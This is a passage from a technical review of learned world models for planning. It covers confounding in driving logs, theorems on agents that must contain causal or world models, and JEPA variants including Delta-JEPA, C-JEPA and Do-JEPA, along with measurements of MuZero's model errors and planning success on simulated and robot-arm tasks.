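The model inherits the error when the policy that collected the data responded to something that affects the outcome but is missing from the model's latent state. The camera may not have recorded it, as when a driver feels ice through the steering wheel. Or the camera may have recorded it but the encoder discarded it, as an image encoder with frozen weights might do with a thin sheen on the road.

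Giving the model a longer history only partly helps. If its input includes the car's earlier speed, the model can predict the logs better by treating a slow car as evidence of ice. Once a planner is choosing the speed, a slow car reflects the planner's own decisions, but the model still treats it as evidence of ice.

MuZero largely avoids this problem when it learns from its own games, because its search chooses moves using the same observations that its encoder receives. A model trained on recordings of other people's actions can still have the problem. For instance, the people who steered the robot arm in V-JEPA 2-AC's data may have seen things that the camera did not record.

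### What exploration fixes

If a coin toss decides the speed, speed and ice are independent, and the logged rates are 0.10 and 0.20 whether or not anyone recorded the ice. Without a record of the ice, the model still cannot distinguish icy trips from dry ones, but its averages are now correct for a planner that cannot distinguish them either.

Mixing a little exploration into old logs may not be enough to reveal the true effect of speed. If a coin toss decides the speed on a tenth of the trips, the combined rates are 0.172 for slow driving and 0.056 for fast. Slow driving still looks more dangerous until about 58 per cent of the trips are random. Marking the random trips solves the problem, because a program can then estimate the effect of speed from those trips alone.

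Wide coverage does not replace randomly chosen actions. The driver's logs contain every combination of road and speed, but they still mislead a model whose inputs leave out the ice. Coverage matters once the inputs include the ice, because if the driver had always slowed down there, the model could only guess what happens at high speed.

### Richens and Everitt on robust agents

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume that an agent already copes well with interventions and ask what it must have learned.

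In their setting, the agent makes one decision to maximise a known utility. Local interventions change the environment by altering a variable without reference to the others, such as forcing it to a value or shifting it by a constant. The setting also allows mixtures, in which a lottery decides which intervention takes place. The agent knows which change has occurred and must choose well without retraining. The best decision must depend on the environment at least sometimes, and the decision must not affect any environment variable that influences the utility.

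If the agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions need finely tuned numbers, for example ones that make a variable change how much the utility varies but never its average.

The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a driver must decide whether to fit winter tyres. The tyres cost 3, and an icy trip without them causes a loss of 4, so fitting them is the better choice if the probability of ice is above 0.75. An experimenter ices the road with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves it alone. If ice naturally occurs with probability $p$, its total probability is $q+(1-q)p$. If the driver starts to fit the tyres at $q=0.5$, then $0.5+0.5p=0.75$, so $p=0.5$. The experimenter has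 learned the natural probability of ice by observing only the driver's choices. Repeating the procedure while also setting an earlier variable, such as overnight frost, shows how that variable affects the ice.

If an agent's expected utility falls short of the best by at most $\delta$, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and the recovered graph may lack some weak links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse: an approximate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these changes, with a loss proportional to the model's error.

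The theorem does not show how to learn the model. If the training data are compatible with several causal structures, as the driver's logs are without the "road" column, training on them alone cannot guarantee an agent that copes with every intervention. The theorem also covers only variables that influence the utility, so an agent could meet its conditions without knowing anything about the vase in the two-room example.

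The result covers only decisions that do not change the environment, which excludes most uses of world models. A robot that pushes a door, for example, changes its environment. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and Ceriscioli and Mohan later published a version that covers them, which is cited in *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026).

### Richens and colleagues on general agents

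In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider new goals in an environment with fixed transition probabilities. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as "reach the door, push it, then return", or a choice between several sequences. They assume that, for every such goal, the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent.

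From the policy of any such agent, an algorithm can recover each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The algorithm asks the agent to choose between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot must push a door ten times, returning to the same position after each attempt, and can aim either for "it opens at most $r$ times" or for "it opens more than $r$ times". If each push works half the time, an optimal agent chooses "more than $r$" up to $r=4$ and "at most $r$" from $r=5$. The point where it switches gives the median number of successes, and therefore the approximate probability that a push works. An agent that sometimes fails switches less precisely, which makes the estimate less accurate.

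| Subgoals $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | True probability $P$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Even an agent that falls 90 per cent short of the best must encode a fairly accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. But that model can still be inaccurate about rare events. An error of 0.005 is five times a true probability of 0.001, so an agent can meet the conditions and still treat a one-in-a-thousand breakage as impossible.

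Richens and colleagues prove that nothing can be recovered from agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. They also tested the algorithm in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, so the guarantee put no useful limit on the error, yet the average error still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

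The theorem shows that a model can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, but Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show the agent uses the model to plan. A robot that looked up every action in a table of histories and goals would have no latent state and predict nothing, yet the algorithm would still extract the transition probabilities from its choices. If an agent did have a learned predictor, the algorithm would test the choices of the whole system, which might be good because the policy network makes up for a poor predictor.

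MuZero and the JEPA planners don't meet the theorem's premises. The theorem requires an agent that accepts many goals, but MuZero normally learns to maximise one reward. LeWorldModel accepts any image as a goal, but it doesn't handle sequences of subgoals, and its only observations are images.

A good model of transitions may also leave some causal questions unanswered, such as which of two variables influences the other. If both change within the same time step, the transition probabilities usually fit either direction. An agent needs to know the direction to adapt to interventions, but not to pursue new goals in an unchanged environment. Later papers address other gaps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops the requirement that the agent observe the full state, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) offers related theorems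 for decisions under uncertainty.

### What interventions must do

Causal representation learning aims to find latent states in which each component is a single causal variable. This is stricter than linear identifiability, which allows each component to be a mixture of several variables. With separate components, a designer could penalise damage to the vase using only the component that represents its condition.

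Liu and colleagues prove that a JEPA-style objective can achieve this for $d$ true variables if the actions vary enough. In the Gaussian version of their model, each variable follows

$$s_{t,i}=f_i(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})+\sigma_i(a_{t-1})\,\epsilon_{t,i}$$

where $\epsilon$ is independent noise, so an action can change both the expected value of a variable and its spread. The theorem asks for $2d+1$ actions whose effects on these quantities are, in a precise sense, linearly independent. Five variables therefore need at least 11 different actions. Each component of the latent state then corresponds to one true variable, though the scale may be distorted and the order shuffled.

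This condition is demanding. It fails if no action affects the clock, or if actions shift only the mean and not the spread, as with a motor whose noise is constant. Recovery might still succeed in these cases, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In simulations, though, results were worse when actions changed only the mean or only the spread. The average correlation between matched components and true variables rose from 0.86 with five distinct actions to 0.96 with fifty.

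A latent state can also contain all the information about the true state without separating it into distinct variables. On a simulated cube task, Liu and colleagues used a nonlinear decoder to recover the true state from PLDM's latent states with an $R^2$ of 0.989, but the matched correlation was only 0.485. Their own model, A-JEPA, had a higher matched correlation in all four visual environments they tried.

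None of this solves the driver's problem, because the theorem assumes that each observation determines the full state and that the noise is independent of the action. Ice that the camera cannot see violates the first assumption, and if the ice is treated as noise, it violates the second.

### Latent states that ignore actions

A JEPA world model can fail in a simpler way, by predicting almost the same future whatever the action. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel for this in *Delta-JEPA*. They took 512 starting points in the Two-Room environment, changed only the last action, and compared the predictions. LeWorldModel's average responses to different actions overlapped heavily and were close to the prediction for no action.

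Their remedy is inverse dynamics, which means training a network to work out the action from its result. Delta-JEPA drops SIGReg and uses the loss

$$L=\lVert \mathrm{pred}(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert D(z_{t+1}-z_t)-a_t\rVert^2$$

where $D$ is the action decoder. (The full version decodes five actions from a longer interval.) If the encoder gave every frame the same code, the difference would always be zero and the decoder could not recover the action. With $\lambda=0$, the model nearly collapsed and almost never reached its goal.

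The decoder receives only the difference between latent states because a decoder that receives both can take a shortcut. On the icy road, such a decoder could predict "slow" whenever it detected ice and be right 90 per cent of the time without using the car's movement. The table gives planning success in per cent, averaged over three training runs. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose.

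| Task | PLDM | LeWorldModel | Delta-JEPA, both states | Delta-JEPA, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 93.7 | 74.9 | 95.9 | 100.0 |
| Reacher | 64.3 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| Push-T | 76.1 | 84.5 | 76.5 | 89.1 |
| Cube | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

Most of the gain on Two-Room and Cube came from decoding actions, whether from both states or from the difference between them. Using the difference mattered mainly on Push-T, where the version that received both states did worse than LeWorldModel.

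Training an encoder so that actions can be decoded from its latent states favours information about whatever the actions move directly. A robot's own movement already reveals the action, so the encoder can achieve a low loss while recording little about other objects, such as a vase. On Push-T, a linear probe read the agent's position more accurately from Delta-JEPA's latent states than from LeWorldModel's (a squared error of 0.004 against 0.017), but read the block's position less accurately (0.189 against 0.041). On Cube, however, the object's position was much easier to read from Delta-JEPA.

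Other groups have added inverse dynamics in different ways. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses it to divide the latent state into controllable and uncontrollable parts, and describes a concurrent system, Sensorimotor World Models, that uses inverse dynamics instead of SIGReg to prevent collapse. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) decodes a whole action sequence from its first and last latent states, in order to keep the directions in which small differences grow, such as the tilt of a balanced pole. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) adds a small action decoder to LeWorldModel and keeps SIGReg. Without the decoder, the model stayed collapsed even when SIGReg's usual weight was cut to a third or tripled.

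These methods make the latent state sensitive to actions, but they do not remove confounding. A car's speed is easy to read from consecutive frames, so the action decoder would do well on the driver's logs even if the predictor still learned the confounded skid rates of 0.18 and 0.04.

### Hiding objects

In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) try to make a model learn how objects affect one another. Their system, C-JEPA, uses a frozen encoder that gives each object its own slot. During training, C-JEPA hides some objects' recent history, except for the earliest frame, which identifies them. The predictor has to use the visible objects and the actions to infer what the hidden objects did, and also has to predict the future.

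Nam and colleagues tested C-JEPA on CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Accuracy on counterfactual questions, such as what would happen without one of the objects, rose from 47.7 to 68.8 per cent when training hid four of the seven slots. With a different encoder, hiding two slots raised it from 41.1 to 60.2 per cent, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1. A separate network, trained on the questions, answered them using C-JEPA's rollouts of the original video, so C-JEPA did not simulate the scene without the object. The improvement shows that the rollouts contain more useful information about interactions.

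On Push-T, C-JEPA succeeded in 88.7 per cent of trials, compared with 76.0 per cent for a version trained without hidden objects and 91.3 per cent for DINO-WM. C-JEPA uses about 1 per cent as many numbers as DINO-WM to represent a frame, and it planned 50 episodes in 673 seconds, while DINO-WM took 5,763.

Nam and colleagues do not claim that C-JEPA identifies causes. Hiding an object changes the predictor's input but not the events that were recorded. If training hid the ice, the predictor would learn to infer it from the driver's slow speed. That inference is correct for the logs but wrong when a planner chooses the car's speed. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) distinguishes more generally between object-centric models, which divide up the state, and causal models, which have to capture how interventions change it.

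### Running the same moment twice

Resani and Shi's system, Do-JEPA, learns from interventions in a simulator. They save the simulator's full state, including its random numbers, and run it twice from that state, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Do-JEPA learns to predict the difference between the two resulting latent states. If the two runs differ only in a car's speed on an icy road, any difference in skidding comes from the speed, because the ice is present in both.

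The control for Do-JEPA trained on both runs as ordinary examples, without comparing them. Relative to this control, the paired loss reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4 per cent in latent space on a LeWorldModel-type network. With natural action sequences, the reduction in physical units was 13.5 per cent. Since the control had the same data, the improvement came from comparing the runs.

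They also built an artificial system of four objects and three irrelevant variables, in which a hidden cause made the irrelevant variables correlate with the action during training. One model had to select the single variable that the action directly affected. It selected an irrelevant one in every test case, even when trained with the loss on paired differences. It selected the right object in 99.95 per cent of cases when training added labels showing which variable had responded immediately in the paired runs, and used a sharper selection setting.

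Training from scratch with the paired loss made ordinary predictions less accurate, but adding the loss to an already trained model did not. The larger obstacle is that the data must come from a simulator that can restore a moment exactly. A real car cannot drive the same stretch of ice twice under identical conditions. For physical robots, the nearest substitute is random actions, which reveal only average effects.

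## Measurements of MuZero's model against the real environment

In a simulated game, a researcher can start MuZero's model and the real game from the same position, feed both the same actions and compare the results. The actions can include ones the agent would never choose, so this method tests predictions that records of its play cannot. However, most of these comparisons are of rewards, so in the two-room example, a model that leaves out the vase would score perfectly even when the actions break it.

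### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar actions

He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. (Their appendix lists only ten random seeds for Breakout.) They used deterministic versions of all three, so a sequence of actions has exactly one true outcome. For $h$ actions, they measured the error

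$$\Big|\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}\big(r_{t+k}-\hat r^{k}\big)\Big|$$

which compares the rewards that the game pays with the rewards that the model predicts. The value network plays no part in it. In Cart Pole, the agent earns one point per step until the pole falls. If a sequence of ten actions drops the pole after six steps but the model predicts a point for all ten, the error is about 3.9.

The models were most reliable on MuZero's own policy, which had produced their training data. Errors were close to zero over the shortest horizons but grew steadily up to the longest ones used in training, ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The models were therefore not value equivalent even for that policy. A low error on familiar play can also be easy to achieve. In Cart Pole, an agent that never drops the pole earns a point at every step, so a model that always predicts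 one point evaluates that agent perfectly without representing the pole.

In all three games, the model's errors were larger for action sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. He and colleagues ran all 256 possible sequences from each sampled state, using eight actions per sequence in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, and ranked them by their probability under MuZero's policy. The pattern became clearer with more training, possibly because the policy became more deterministic.

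No sensible player would choose most of those sequences, so He and colleagues also tested each model on policies from other points in the same agent's training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later, better policies. This limits planning, because a search can find a better policy only if the model predicts that the policy is better. The effect barely appeared in Breakout over five steps. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger and the effect was more pronounced.

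### Search without the policy prior

To measure how much these errors harm planning, He and colleagues ran the tree search with both the learned model and the true one. They guided each search with either MuZero's policy prior or a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model, so that the results would depend more on the model itself.

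| Search with the learned model | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | Partly works | Fails | Fails |
| Policy prior | Beats the policy network alone | Beats the policy network alone | Does not beat the policy network alone |

Search did much better with the true model than with the learned one. With the learned model and the policy prior, search improved on the policy network only modestly, and only with enough simulations.

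He and colleagues propose that the policy prior keeps the search where the model is accurate. Because the prior is trained to imitate MuZero's own searches, it favours the kinds of actions that are common in the training data. They checked this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. Simulated action sequences had smaller value errors under the policy prior than under a uniform prior, and the search stayed closer to the policy prior.

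AlphaZero searches with the true rules, so a long enough search can correct a poor prior, and a good prior mainly saves time. When MuZero searched with its learned model but without the prior, extra simulations did not quickly make up for the prior's absence. Staying close to the prior helps protect the search from the model's errors, but it also makes the search unlikely to find a good plan to which the prior assigns a low probability.

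The test was harsher than normal use because it replaced the value network's estimate at each new node with random moves played inside the model. In Lunar Lander, these ran for up to 128 steps, although training had covered only ten. The model is also least accurate on random moves. The failures show that the learned model cannot replace a simulator, but they don't measure how well MuZero plans in ordinary play. In ordinary play, search beat the policy network throughout training in all three games, but some of that advantage may come from the value network.

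He et al. also limit their conclusions to plain MuZero. They did not test variants with a consistency loss, such as EfficientZero and TD-MPC2, and they suggest that models trained with such a loss may generalise better when data are scarce.

### What the search contributes

A model with these weaknesses still supports very strong play, partly because much of the search's benefit comes during training. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied MuZero on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 by 9 board, and the simulated control tasks Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid.

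MuZero uses search to choose moves during training, to compute the policy targets, and to choose moves after training. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off. Scores in the table are scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100, and each figure is a median across tasks.

| Moves during training | Policy targets | Moves after training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
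| Policy network | One-step lookahead | Policy network | 46.7 |
| Policy network | Full search | Policy network | 68.5 |
| Full search | One-step lookahead | Policy network | 66.7 |
| Full search | Full search | Policy network | 90.3 |
| Full search | Full search | Full search | 100 |

Searching after training adds only about ten points, although it was crucial in Acrobot and Go. The score of 46.7 comes from a model trained to predict one step ahead, while the other versions were trained to predict five. Some of the improvement over 46.7 may therefore come from better latent states rather than deeper search. This confound doesn't affect the rise from 66.7 to 90.3, because both versions were trained to predict five steps and differ only in how they computed the policy targets.

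MuZero still learned reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go, when Hamrick and colleagues limited its search tree to two steps during training. Deeper trees helped in Sokoban, Go, Ms. Pacman and Acrobot but hurt performance in Minipacman. The number of simulations mattered in every task, and in many tasks, using too many made the trained policy worse. When they gave trained agents 625 simulations instead of the usual 10 to 50, the median score across tasks (excluding Go) fell 4.7 points below its usual level, which may reflect compounding model errors.

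Replacing the learned model with the real simulator in trained agents raised the median score by only about two points. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled with 625 simulations, but its simulator also includes information about when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent cannot tell from the few frames it sees.

He and colleagues found a much larger advantage for the true model than Hamrick and colleagues did. The two results are compatible because Hamrick and colleagues kept MuZero's trained policy and value networks, which left little for a better model to improve. He and colleagues removed the value network, and in some searches the policy prior as well, so the search relied far more on the model.

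Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy prior. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator. Since the simulator's predictions were exact, the likely cause is the value network, which is less accurate for situations that the agent rarely reaches. The policy prior therefore protects the search from errors in both the model's predictions and the value network's estimates.

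The same dependence limited generalization. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off well below those of agents trained on the new type of maze. An accurate model could not make up for policy and value networks that had not learned to handle unfamiliar mazes.

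He and colleagues speculate that MuZero succeeds mainly because learning a model improves its policy and value networks, and that planning adds comparatively little. Muesli's results support this for Atari, where it matched MuZero without deep search. So does the small benefit of searching after training. But the rise from 66.7 to 90.3 came from deeper search alone, and Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero's learned model supports searches far longer than those used in training. The speculation fits many Atari and control tasks better than it fits Go.

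### Where the predicted latent states go

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, examined MuZero's latent space directly, rather than through errors in predicted rewards. They used MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The true state is two numbers, the car's position and speed. They gave MuZero a latent state of four or eight numbers, which they could project into three dimensions and plot.

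The encoder recovered much of the true layout of positions and speeds, although MuZero was trained only on targets derived from rewards. It also stretched the layout so that states the car can easily move between lay close together. For one successful run, encoding every real observation gave one path through the latent space, and encoding only the first observation and letting the predictor produce the rest gave another. The two paths would coincide if the predictor matched the encoder, but the predicted path repeatedly ran through a different region.

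This drift does not necessarily make the predicted rewards wrong. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* explains why in its linear setting, where the cost to predict is the squared length of the latent state. The states $(3,4)$ and $(-4,3)$ both have cost 25, because one is a rotation of the other. A predictor trained only to get the next cost right may output $(-4,3)$ where the encoder would produce $(3,4)$, and its next prediction then starts from the wrong state.

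The paper's MuZero-style method adds a step that aligns the two sets of coordinates. With this step, it provably finds a controller whose excess cost shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of recorded time steps. Predicting costs over several steps, as MuZero does, can also address the problem. A flexible neural network may still end up with separate regions for encoded states and its own predictions, because it can learn different dynamics for each. De Vries and colleagues suggest that this could waste some of what the network learns, because experience in one region may not carry over to the other.

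In a test of the practical effect, "blindfolded" agents received a real observation only once every set number of steps and relied on predicted states in between. Every version of MuZero still solved MountainCar with ten steps between observations, although training had covered only three. One version solved it with 200. These results come from a single training run per version on a very simple task, but they show that predicted latent states can support good decisions without resembling those encoded from real observations.

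The version that lasted 200 steps had an extra loss much like EfficientZero's consistency loss. This loss also sped up learning in MountainCar, where reward is rare, although plain MuZero eventually performed as well. The loss brought no clear benefit in Cart Pole, where rewards arrive at every step.

### Decoding predicted positions

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns latent states back into pictures. They used 9 by 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, adding a consistency loss for the Atari games. The extra losses train the network to keep visual detail, so the results may overstate what a plain MuZero model records. Adding the decoder did not consistently raise or lower playing strength.

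In the board games, the decoded positions stayed accurate for several predicted steps but were blurred by step 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred or disappeared sooner, and errors grew much larger after the five steps used in training. All the models did worse on positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer encountered.

In Breakout, the decoder often failed to show the ball even when the encoder had just received the real frame. The agent averaged 359 points, which would be very hard without information about the ball. The ball covers few pixels, so leaving it out barely raises the decoder's training loss. If an object is missing from a decoded picture, that is therefore weak evidence that the latent state lacks it.

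Guei and colleagues also suggest why inaccurate predictions may do limited harm. Tree search averages many value estimates for each action. If each estimate is the true value $\mu$ plus an error $\delta_i$, the average of $n$ estimates is

$$\bar X=\mu+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

and the errors cancel if they scatter evenly around zero. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 predicted steps gave much smaller errors than using a single step. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, apparently because the errors were mostly in the same direction.

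They measured this cancellation along games that the agents had played. Errors may cancel less well inside a search tree, since a search returns most often to the branches that look best, and some look best because their values are too high. More simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, but play in Breakout and Ms. Pacman got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations.

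The search tree also contains positions that cannot occur in a real game, such as those reached by moves made after one player has won. In Gomoku, the decoded pictures of these positions were blurred, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game, so the model still encoded who had won even when it no longer encoded where the stones were.

### A loss that favours too little randomness

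A model's errors may come from missing data or from a flawed training loss. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) that value-based losses like MuZero's can be lower for a wrong model than for a correct one when the model samples its predictions from a probability distribution. They call such a loss uncalibrated.

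Suppose a push opens the door 60 per cent of the time. An open door is worth 8 and a shut one is worth 4, so the push is worth 6.4 on average. A stochastic model draws "open" or "shut" independently of what really happens, so even a correct model's draw often differs from the real result. Training compares the values of the two.

| Model's probability of "open" | Predicted average value | Mean squared error | Error minus the model's variance |
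|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | 6.4 | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 7.04 | 4.48 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.40 | 6.40 |

The ordinary loss is lowest for the model in which a push always opens the door. For a real result worth $y$, the loss contains an unwanted term:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat z)-y)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat z)]-y\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big[V(\hat z)\big]$$

The variance term penalises the model for being random, even if the world is random. Voelcker and colleagues estimate this variance from two or more draws and subtract it, which gives the correct model the lowest loss in the table.

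The correction does not fix the value network. When the model samples "open" but the real door stays shut, a MuZero-style loss trains the value of "open" towards 4. Over many pushes, the values of both "open" and "shut" approach 6.4, even if the model is perfect. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the value network with a separate loss.

Standard MuZero's deterministic model avoids these problems because a single latent state worth 6.4 can represent both outcomes. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under some continuity conditions, a deterministic latent model can always predict the correct average value one step ahead. He and colleagues measured errors in deterministic models of deterministic games, so this flaw cannot explain them. Those errors more likely came from a shortage of data on unfamiliar actions.

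A consistency loss complicates this solution because it pulls the prediction towards the average of the two codes. The value of that average code is 6.4 only if value changes linearly across the latent space.

Voelcker and colleagues tested their correction on small random environments, where it gave the most accurate values except when the environment was nearly deterministic. In simulated control tasks, it clearly improved a MuZero-style learner with a stochastic model on a humanoid but had less effect on a simulated dog. On the dog tasks, stochastic models outperformed deterministic ones even though the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues attribute this to the learner exploiting the model's errors less, the same benefit that Ha and Schmidhuber got from adding randomness to their fireball game.

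## Planning trials with JEPA models in simulation and on robots

Most tests of JEPA world models measure how often a planner using the model reaches its goal. They rarely compare individual predictions with the real environment, which He and colleagues did for MuZero. A success rate is easy to understand, but it depends on the planner, the training data and the difficulty of the goals as well as on the model.

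### LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and PLDM

Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks. For each trial they picked a random moment in a recorded episode and used the frame from 25 steps later as the goal picture. The agent had 50 steps to reach the goal, twice as many as the recording took, so every goal was reachable.

Each prediction covers five simulation steps, so a rollout of five predictions covers 25. CEM sampled 300 action sequences per round and kept the best 30, for up to 30 rounds in Push-T and 10 in the other tasks. The agent carried out the whole 25-step plan before planning again, so it could make only two plans per trial.

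| Task | Training recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T: push a T-shaped block into place | 20,000 expert episodes | LeWorldModel 96.0%, DINO-WM 92.0%, PLDM 78.0% |
| Reacher: bend a two-joint arm into a target pose | 10,000 episodes from a trained policy | LeWorldModel ahead of both |
| Cube: move a cube with a robot arm | 10,000 scripted episodes | DINO-WM slightly ahead of LeWorldModel |
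| Two-Room: go through a door to a target | 10,000 noisy scripted episodes | PLDM and DINO-WM ahead of LeWorldModel |

The Push-T figures are averages over three training runs, all tested on the same 50 trials. LeWorldModel's lead over DINO-WM is two trials out of 50, too few to rank the two with confidence. Its lead over PLDM is nine trials. LeWorldModel also beat a version of DINO-WM that received proprioception (measurements of the agent's own body, such as its position).

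The comparison may be somewhat unfair to PLDM. Maes and colleagues tried 256 settings of its loss weights on Push-T and used the best one for every task, whereas PLDM's developers had tuned the weights separately for each environment. LeWorldModel's score also depends on dropout and on the size of its predictor. Dropout randomly switches off a tenth of the standard predictor's internal signals during training. Without it, success on Push-T fell from 96 per cent to 78 per cent, which equals PLDM's score. A smaller predictor scored 81 per cent and a larger one 87.

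In the Delta-JEPA experiments, LeWorldModel scored more than 11 points lower on Push-T than its developers had reported, and it did worse than PLDM on Two-Room. One possible reason for the Two-Room result is that SIGReg has difficulty with very simple scenes. But a linear probe recovers the agent's position equally well from both models' latent states, so Maes and colleagues suspect the predictor or the planner more than a loss of information in the encoder.

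LeWorldModel's clearest advantage is speed. It completed a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. With the same amount of computation, LeWorldModel did much better on Push-T and also on Cube, though DINO-WM did slightly better on Cube when it had no time limit.

Earlier trials compared DINO-WM and PLDM with different methods. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PLDM generalised better on two-dimensional navigation than several reinforcement-learning methods that train a policy to reach goals. Its advantage was largest when the recordings showed poor behaviour, since a planner can combine useful pieces of bad episodes. DINO-WM beat TD-MPC2 at reaching goals from recordings without reward labels. TD-MPC2 normally learns from rewards, so this result is little evidence of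 which model is better when rewards are available.

### V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories on Franka arms, which are common in research. The tasks were reaching a position, grasping an object, and picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Terver and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2-AC outperformed Octo, a model that maps camera images and a goal directly to robot actions. V-JEPA 2-AC planned only a short way ahead, and pictures of intermediate goals set the order of the steps. The trials are therefore evidence that the model can guide short movements on a real robot, but they do not test whether it can plan a long task by itself.

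Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes with a model that generates pixels. At those speeds, a pick-and-place task with the 18 planning steps described earlier would need nearly 5 minutes of computation with V-JEPA 2-AC and about 72 minutes with the other model. Sixteen seconds is still too slow for tasks in which objects move while the robot is planning.

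The results were also sensitive to the camera's position. The model has to infer from the image which way an arm movement will appear, which depends on the viewpoint. Terver and colleagues had the same problem when they moved models trained on Droid, the robot recordings that V-JEPA 2-AC learned from, to a simulated kitchen called Robocasa. They had to adjust the simulated camera to roughly match Droid's before the models could predict a sequence of actions well. Even then, their best model always predicted the arm too far to the left in the reaching task.

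They also found a mistake in the code behind the published V-JEPA 2-AC results. One part of the loss was meant to train the model to predict two steps ahead from its own first prediction, but it trained the model to repeat that prediction instead. After they fixed the mistake and retrained the model, it produced much better plans on recordings of a real arm than the public version did. The design may therefore be capable of more than the robot trials showed.

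### Comparing designs under one protocol

Terver and colleagues tested which design choices affect planning success by starting from DINO-WM without proprioception and changing one component at a time. All their models use a frozen encoder, so the results concern the predictor and planner more than encoder training.

The simulated tasks were a maze, a two-room environment called Wall, Push-T, and two reaching tasks from the robot benchmark Metaworld, one of them with a wall in the way. For real robots, the researchers used Droid. They tested the Droid models in Robocasa without further training, and on 16 videos of a Franka arm in their own laboratory. The video test compared the planner's actions with those the arm had made in the video, without moving a robot. The error was converted into a score, so a plan that reaches the goal by a different route loses points.

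Most tests used 96 trials, but those on the videos used 64 and those on Robocasa used 32. The results below are averages over three training runs and several late stages of training. They are percentages of successful trials, except in the last row.

| Task | DINO-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC (retrained) | Best new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 81.6 | | 83.9 |
| Wall | 64.1 | | 78.8 |
| Push-T | 66.0 | | 70.2 |
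| Metaworld, reach | 44.8 | | 58.2 |
| Metaworld, reach round a wall | 35.1 | | 41.6 |
| Robocasa, reach | 19.1 | 16.2 | 25.4 |
| Robocasa, place | 21.7 | 33.1 | 30.7 |
| Real-arm videos, action score | 39.4 | 42.9 | 48.2 |

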